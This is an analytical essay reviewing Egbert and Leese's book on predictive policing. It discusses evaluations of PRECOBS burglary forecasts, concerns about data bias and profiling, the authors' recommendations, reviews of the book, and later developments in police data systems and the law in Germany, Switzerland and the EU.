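Gerstner's first evaluation, from October 2015 to April 2016, had no control group. He found that near repeats had become less common in the areas the program monitored, even in the city of Karlsruhe, where burglaries rose by 58 percent. In Stuttgart, fewer repeats followed alerts that received more intensive police work. He considered the effect on crime unclear and probably moderate. The state's data protection commissioner (LfDI Baden-Württemberg) was harsher, summarising the study in the press release *Big Data bei der Polizei?* (2017) as showing hardly any positive effects.

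For the second pilot, Gerstner and Dohse ran an experiment during the winter of 2017–18 and published the results after *Criminal Futures* had appeared. Operators reviewed alerts as usual, then entered the number of each accepted alert into a web application, which randomly determined whether the local police would receive it. When an alert was withheld, the local police patrolled as they saw fit. Gerstner and Dohse thought withholding alerts was ethical because nobody had shown that they prevented burglaries, and because the officers might be more useful elsewhere. Operators could override the result if they saw an unusual local problem, and did so five times.

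The table gives the share of alerts with no further burglary within 500 metres and seven days.

| Type of alert | Passed on | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 71 of 95 (75%) | 60 of 76 (79%) |
| Automatic alerts | 18 of 22 (82%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Alerts operators created near a monitored area | 46 of 63 (73%) | 47 of 56 (84%) |

The totals include 12 alerts of another type. None of the differences is statistically significant, and the overall result was slightly better when the alert was withheld. If every repeat burglary is counted instead, there were 34 after the 95 alerts that were sent out (0.36 per alert) and 30 after the 76 that were withheld (0.39 per alert).

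Gerstner and Dohse then used a model that adjusted for other differences between the alerts, including the distance to the nearest major road junction and the increase in police presence. In this model, passing on an alert prevented an average of 0.29 burglaries, a statistically significant effect. They describe the effect as very moderate and admit it is hard to explain why it appears only after these adjustments.

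The result adjusted for police presence is less trustworthy than the simple comparison, which shows no benefit. Alerts are supposed to work by increasing police presence, so the adjustment removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. A repeat burglary also brings more police to the area, so police presence can be a result of burglary as well as an influence on it.

It doesn't show that the alerts were useless either. With so few cases, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a fall in the share of alerts with a repeat from 21 percent to about 6 percent. The automatic alerts look more promising, but there were only 40 of them. Gerstner and Dohse suspect that forecasts work mainly because of the location and less because of the burglar's method. If so, the program's elaborate lists of professional and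 amateur details may contribute little.

Even on the favourable estimate, preventing a burglary took a lot of police time. Police recorded about 79 hours of work per alert in Stuttgart and about 31 in Karlsruhe. If each alert prevented 0.29 burglaries in both places, preventing one took roughly 270 hours in Stuttgart and 110 in Karlsruhe. The program's coverage was also limited. During the first pilot, only three of 69 burglaries in the rural district of Calw fell in or near the areas it monitored.

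### Other measures of success

The evaluations in other German states did not demonstrate an effect on burglary, but their conclusions were more positive. *Kooperative Evaluation des Projektes SKALA* (2018), by the state police of North Rhine-Westphalia (LKA NRW) and the research institute GISS, used six criteria. Only one was whether burglaries had fallen and more cases had been solved. The others included whether the system had calculated risks for all the neighbourhoods, whether departments had integrated the estimates into daily work and whether they could send out patrols more effectively. Police in Lower Saxony also found no direct effect of PreMAP on crime, but credited it with improving communication between units and speeding up the introduction of mobile devices.

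Egbert and Leese cite no Swiss evaluation with a control group. The Zurich cantonal police stopped using PRECOBS in 2019 mainly for practical reasons, such as the difficulty of connecting it to their other systems and the number of burglaries it needed to be useful.

Egbert and Leese present the broader criteria partly as a clever way around the lack of proof and partly as a sensible recognition of how hard it is to change a police force. Their fieldwork supports the second view. Getting a forecast from a database to a patrol car was an achievement, and a department that has learned to do it can pass on other information the same way. The think tank interface similarly argued that the approach had enough other benefits to be worth pursuing, although its effect on crime could hardly be proved.

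That is a reasonable argument for continuing an experiment, but a poor one for calling it a success. Politicians introduced the software to reduce burglary, and a system can send every risk calculation to every station on time without preventing a single break-in. The other benefits also need a comparison, because a force can buy mobile devices or improve its reporting forms without forecasting anything. Neither evaluation, as Egbert and Leese describe it, shows that the software was the cheapest way to get those benefits.

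## Discrimination, the authors' recommendations and the book's reception

Even software that prevents burglaries can do harm if the police treat people unfairly while using it. In *Criminal Futures*, Egbert and Leese discuss four such concerns: biased crime data, greater suspicion of people in risk areas, a focus on the symptoms of crime, and weaker accountability.

Software companies and police representatives often dismissed such concerns because place-based programs process no data about individuals. Some advertised forecasting as a cure for prejudice, arguing that a computer has no bias about skin colour. Egbert and Leese reply that this image of neutrality can do harm, because a police force can cite a calculation to justify practices that people would otherwise question. Critics have called this "tech-washing".

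Because Egbert and Leese also draw on the mostly American literature, the four concerns differ in how much support they get from the fieldwork.

### Biased crime data

The police know only about crimes that somebody reports or an officer discovers. Nobody involved in a drug deal is likely to report it, so police records of drug dealing mostly show where officers have looked.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but the police patrol the first twice as often, so they record 20 offences there and 10 in the second. A program that uses these records will rate the first neighbourhood as riskier. More patrols then go there and find more dealing, which seems to confirm the forecast. This can affect ethnic minorities even if the program has no data on ethnicity, because ethnicity is often linked to where people live.

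Egbert and Leese took their account of this feedback loop from other researchers, mostly American, and did not observe it themselves. The American evidence is also more mixed than their chapter suggests. They cite a 2018 article by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler on the unequal risk of arrest, but do not discuss its main result. In a randomised experiment in Los Angeles, the ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between patrols directed by software and those directed by human analysts. However, Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, and the software could still have reproduced an existing bias without making it worse.

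Egbert and Leese acknowledge that burglary is less affected by the problem, since insured victims usually report it. Patrols also don't discover many more burglaries by looking harder. Some bias is still possible because uninsured households have less reason to call the police. The software would then underestimate the risk in their neighbourhoods, and residents would get too little protection rather than too many patrols.

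The concern becomes more serious when companies extend their software to other crimes. PRECOBS Enterprise, a new version introduced in 2019, was also meant to cover shoplifting, pickpocketing, robbery, property damage and sexual offences. The police learn about these crimes less reliably than about burglary. Shoplifting figures, for example, depend on how closely shops watch their customers.

### Suspicion in risk areas

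During the fieldwork, patrol officers told Egbert and Leese that in risk areas they were more likely to check people who did not seem to fit the neighbourhood. They openly admitted that they regarded people from Eastern Europe as potential burglars by default, going by their looks or licence plates.

Many officers believed that professional burglars from Eastern Europe travelled around the continent, helped by the lack of border controls. Egbert and Leese say there is no evidence that Eastern Europeans commit a disproportionate share of recorded burglaries. But if the police mainly check Eastern Europeans, they will mainly catch Eastern European burglars. The stereotype then persists because arrest figures and the officers' own experience appear to confirm it. Better burglary data would not prevent this, because PRECOBS does not use information about the offender's origin.

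How much the alerts add is less clear, since an officer can stop the same car on an ordinary patrol. Egbert and Leese infer that an alert lowers the threshold for a check. They refer to "ecological contamination", which means police extending an area's bad reputation to everyone they meet there. But a PRECOBS risk area may be a quiet, wealthy street that has had a single professional-looking burglary. Outsiders are more likely than residents to attract suspicion there.

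Egbert and Leese did not count identity checks. The police could test the inference with an experiment like the later one by Gerstner and Dohse, which randomly withheld alerts. They would have to record whom they stopped in areas with alerts and in areas where alerts were withheld.

Egbert and Leese also worry that patrols could confuse the software's risk areas with what German law calls danger zones, where officers may search bags without reasonable suspicion. A software alert does not give officers that power. The warning is reasonable, but Egbert and Leese do not report a case of such confusion.

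### Symptoms and causes

A burglary forecast gives a place and a period of a few days, but not the reasons people commit burglary, so the obvious response is to send a patrol. Egbert and Leese argue that this encourages the police to concentrate on problems they can count and map. The police may then neglect the causes of crime, as well as offences that are harder to map, such as white-collar crime.

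This is an argument, not a finding from the fieldwork. Egbert and Leese do not describe a department that cut a social programme or a fraud unit to pay for PRECOBS. Few people would object to better door locks, although they don't address the causes of burglary either. The concern is strongest when it is about competition for staff and money, because officers who work dozens of hours on a single alert can't use those hours for anything else.

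Police in one German state have also responded to forecasts by sending local officers on foot to talk to residents in predicted areas, while prevention specialists have set up stands to display burglar-proof windows and locks. These measures don't address poverty or addiction, but they can last longer than a patrol. The same force also used checkpoints to look for vehicles it considered suspicious, such as vans with Eastern European licence plates, so a wider range of responses does not necessarily reduce profiling.

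### Accountability

The police should be able to explain why they patrolled one street and not another. Egbert and Leese argue that this becomes difficult if a company keeps its code secret or if the calculation is too complex for an analyst to follow. Several German and Swiss departments told them that this secrecy was a major reason for developing their own software.

In-house development solves only part of the problem. North Rhine-Westphalia's own system, SKALA, uses machine learning and is probably harder to follow than PRECOBS, which uses fixed rules. Egbert and Leese concede that opacity may be a comparatively minor problem for simple programs. They don't give an example of a PRECOBS alert that a department couldn't explain.

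Trade secrets may also matter less than Egbert and Leese suggest. For *Infrastructure shortcuts*, Daniel Marciniak interviewed 18 police analysts and planners in Britain and the United States and 12 employees of predictive policing companies. One developer thought the company could publish its algorithms without losing its market position, because the difficult part was the "plumbing" in the background. If that is true of other companies, police forces could demand more openness when they buy software.

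Egbert and Leese found that public information about the programs was often sparse and that departments were reluctant to discuss their tools. People who live in a risk area can therefore know nothing about a program, even if its operator understands it well.

### The seven recommendations

The book ends with advice for politicians, police chiefs, analysts and patrol officers:

1. Treat data as a partial account that somebody produced for a particular purpose, and be especially sceptical of data from outside the police.
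2. Keep analysis tools transparent and comprehensible, whether the police buy them or build them.
3. Rule out full automation in principle. The software should not withhold information from analysts or go past critical points without their approval.
4. Let humans make all decisions, encourage them to question the software, and give them a formal right to override it.
5. When passing on a risk estimate, state clearly that it describes a possibility and is not evidence.
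6. Make patrol officers aware that a forecast can change how they see people and deal with them.
7. Assess what the software can and cannot do, and use it alongside long-term programmes on the causes of crime.

The departments in the study already followed much of the advice on automation and human decisions. But a formal right to override the software would not remove junior operators' fear of blame, so the four-eyes rule would be a useful addition.

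The advice on communicating risk would be easy to follow. An operator could add a line to the memo on how reliable the data were and how confident they felt about the alert.

Raising awareness among officers seems a weak remedy for profiling, because those who openly describe Eastern Europeans as likely burglars already know whom they suspect. Recording every identity check in a risk area would at least let supervisors see whom their officers stop.

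In their recommendation on transparency, Egbert and Leese also do not ask police forces to publish anything, although they criticise the lack of public information. They do mention a proposal by the American legal scholar Andrew Ferguson to apply the analysis to the police themselves, by searching complaints about officers for patterns of misconduct.

### Reviews

Reviewers particularly valued the fieldwork. Claudio Altenhain (2021), in *Rezension*, described the book as arguably the first book-length examination of predictive policing in practice. He thought it avoided the common mistakes of treating the technology as an unstoppable force and dismissing it as just another gadget. The title of Kira Vrist Rønn's review, *Debugging the techno-utopian myth of predictive policing* (2021), emphasises the book's challenge to exaggerated promises. Nikolaus Poechhacker (2022) called it by far the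 most comprehensive and best-informed study of the subject he had encountered, and especially liked the chapter on maps.

Poechhacker mainly criticized the book for saying too little about translation and the theory behind it, actor-network theory, which studies how people and objects act together. Saying more would have helped readers new to the field. The book does introduce the theory in its third chapter, and the path from the crime scene to the patrol car is easy to follow without knowing more.

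He also found the discussion of fairness, accountability and transparency worthwhile but "hardly surprising". This seems the more important criticism, because much of that chapter repeats a general literature that other scholars could have summarised. The officers' remarks about Eastern Europeans, by contrast, could only have come from fieldwork.

Altenhain hoped for similar studies in other countries. Marciniak's interviews partly provide this, though he spoke to analysts and companies rather than patrol officers. Altenhain also thought that police forces' desire for ever larger databases, one of the book's themes, deserved more critical attention.

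### From forecasts to shared data systems

Egbert and Leese predicted that burglary software would contribute to "platformization", the joining of separate police databases and tools into one shared data system. Forecasting requires recent data in a consistent format, and the pilots showed departments how poorly their databases worked together. One senior officer wanted to stop querying 35 databases to learn something about a person. A program also uses data only from its own jurisdiction, so a burglar who works across a cantonal border may not produce a recognisable pattern on either side. Once the police connect their databases, they can use more demanding software, which gives them a reason to connect even more.

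Some of this was already happening. In September 2019, police in north-western Switzerland agreed on a formal exchange of data for crime analysis, citing PRECOBS as one reason. Germany's Police 2020 programme aimed to bring together the databases of all its police forces. Since 2018, police in Hesse had used hessenDATA, which is based on software from the American company Palantir and searches several databases at once.

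Egbert and Leese warned that such systems could blur the distinction between forecasts about places and forecasts about people. PRECOBS was moving in this direction. Its Enterprise version could send automatic warnings about selected places, objects, events or persons. Some police also used it to estimate where graffiti sprayers might live, on the assumption that they start spraying near their homes.

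But shared systems might well have spread without burglary forecasts. Police have other reasons to connect databases, including terrorism and organised crime. Marciniak also describes how many British forces moved their databases to commercial cloud services during the pandemic so that officers could work from home. Other companies can then sell analysis tools that plug into the same servers. Marciniak calls this an "infrastructure shortcut", because the police get advanced analysis without building the systems themselves, but lose some understanding of them and control over their design.

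### What became of the software

Egbert and Leese also thought it "a safe bet" that predictive policing was here to stay, and the people they interviewed agreed. This has turned out to be too confident for PRECOBS, since three of the six departments that used it have dropped it. Baden-Württemberg and the canton of Zurich decided in 2019 to develop their own approaches. Basel-Land stopped in 2020 because, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Precobs* (2023), the program no longer met the increased requirements of crime analysis. AlgorithmWatch does not mention a withdrawal in Aargau. The canton of Solothurn, which was not part of the study, decided against PRECOBS and uses the program Picar to map crimes and compare images.

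AlgorithmWatch adds that the Swiss cantons with PRECOBS were far from the best at reducing burglary. This is weak evidence against the software, since cantons with a serious burglary problem had more reason to buy it.

By about 2024, only a few German forces still used forecasting software. One state police office had kept its own machine-learning system, which produced new burglary forecasts every week. In the United States, PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and began to emphasise patrol management, and another company bought parts of it in 2023. Marciniak suggests that predictive policing may already have peaked in popularity.

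Shared data systems have done better. Bavaria, one of the first German states to use PRECOBS, now has a Palantir-based system called VeRA. Police use it to combine their existing records in a particular case, not to forecast where burglaries will happen. The state's interior ministry lists 63 uses between 20 May 2025 and 22 April 2026 in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum* (2026). Some concerned threats to life or freedom, but 16 entries mention property or other assets.

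The ministry did not say how often VeRA had led to a success, because staff would have had to go through the files by hand. It nevertheless called the system valuable and said comparable analyses used to take several weeks. Even if the analyses are now faster, that does not show that VeRA prevents crimes. Baden-Württemberg's parliament changed the state's police law in November 2025 to allow a similar system.

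Egbert and Leese were therefore right about the growth of shared data systems, but these have partly replaced burglary forecasting instead of expanding it.

### New legal limits

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that provisions on automated data analysis in the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg violated the constitutional right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over their personal data. The court reasoned that combining existing records can reveal something new about a person, including someone the police do not suspect of anything, and therefore needs its own justification. It did not prohibit such analysis altogether.

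How much justification the police need depends on how much data they combine and what methods they use. A serious intrusion requires a sufficiently concrete danger to something as important as life or liberty. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to revise its law. The ruling supports Egbert and Leese's warning about shared data systems, but has little bearing on PRECOBS in its original form, which did not analyse data about individuals.

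The European Union's AI Act deals with predictions more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. According to the European Commission's guidelines, place-based forecasts generally fall outside this ban. A simple program like the original PRECOBS may not count as AI under the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The Act also doesn't bind Swiss police forces.

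The ban also does not prevent the kind of profiling that officers described to Egbert and Leese. If an alert sends a patrol to a neighbourhood and the officers stop a car because of its Eastern European licence plate, the ban does not apply, because no AI system has assessed the driver.
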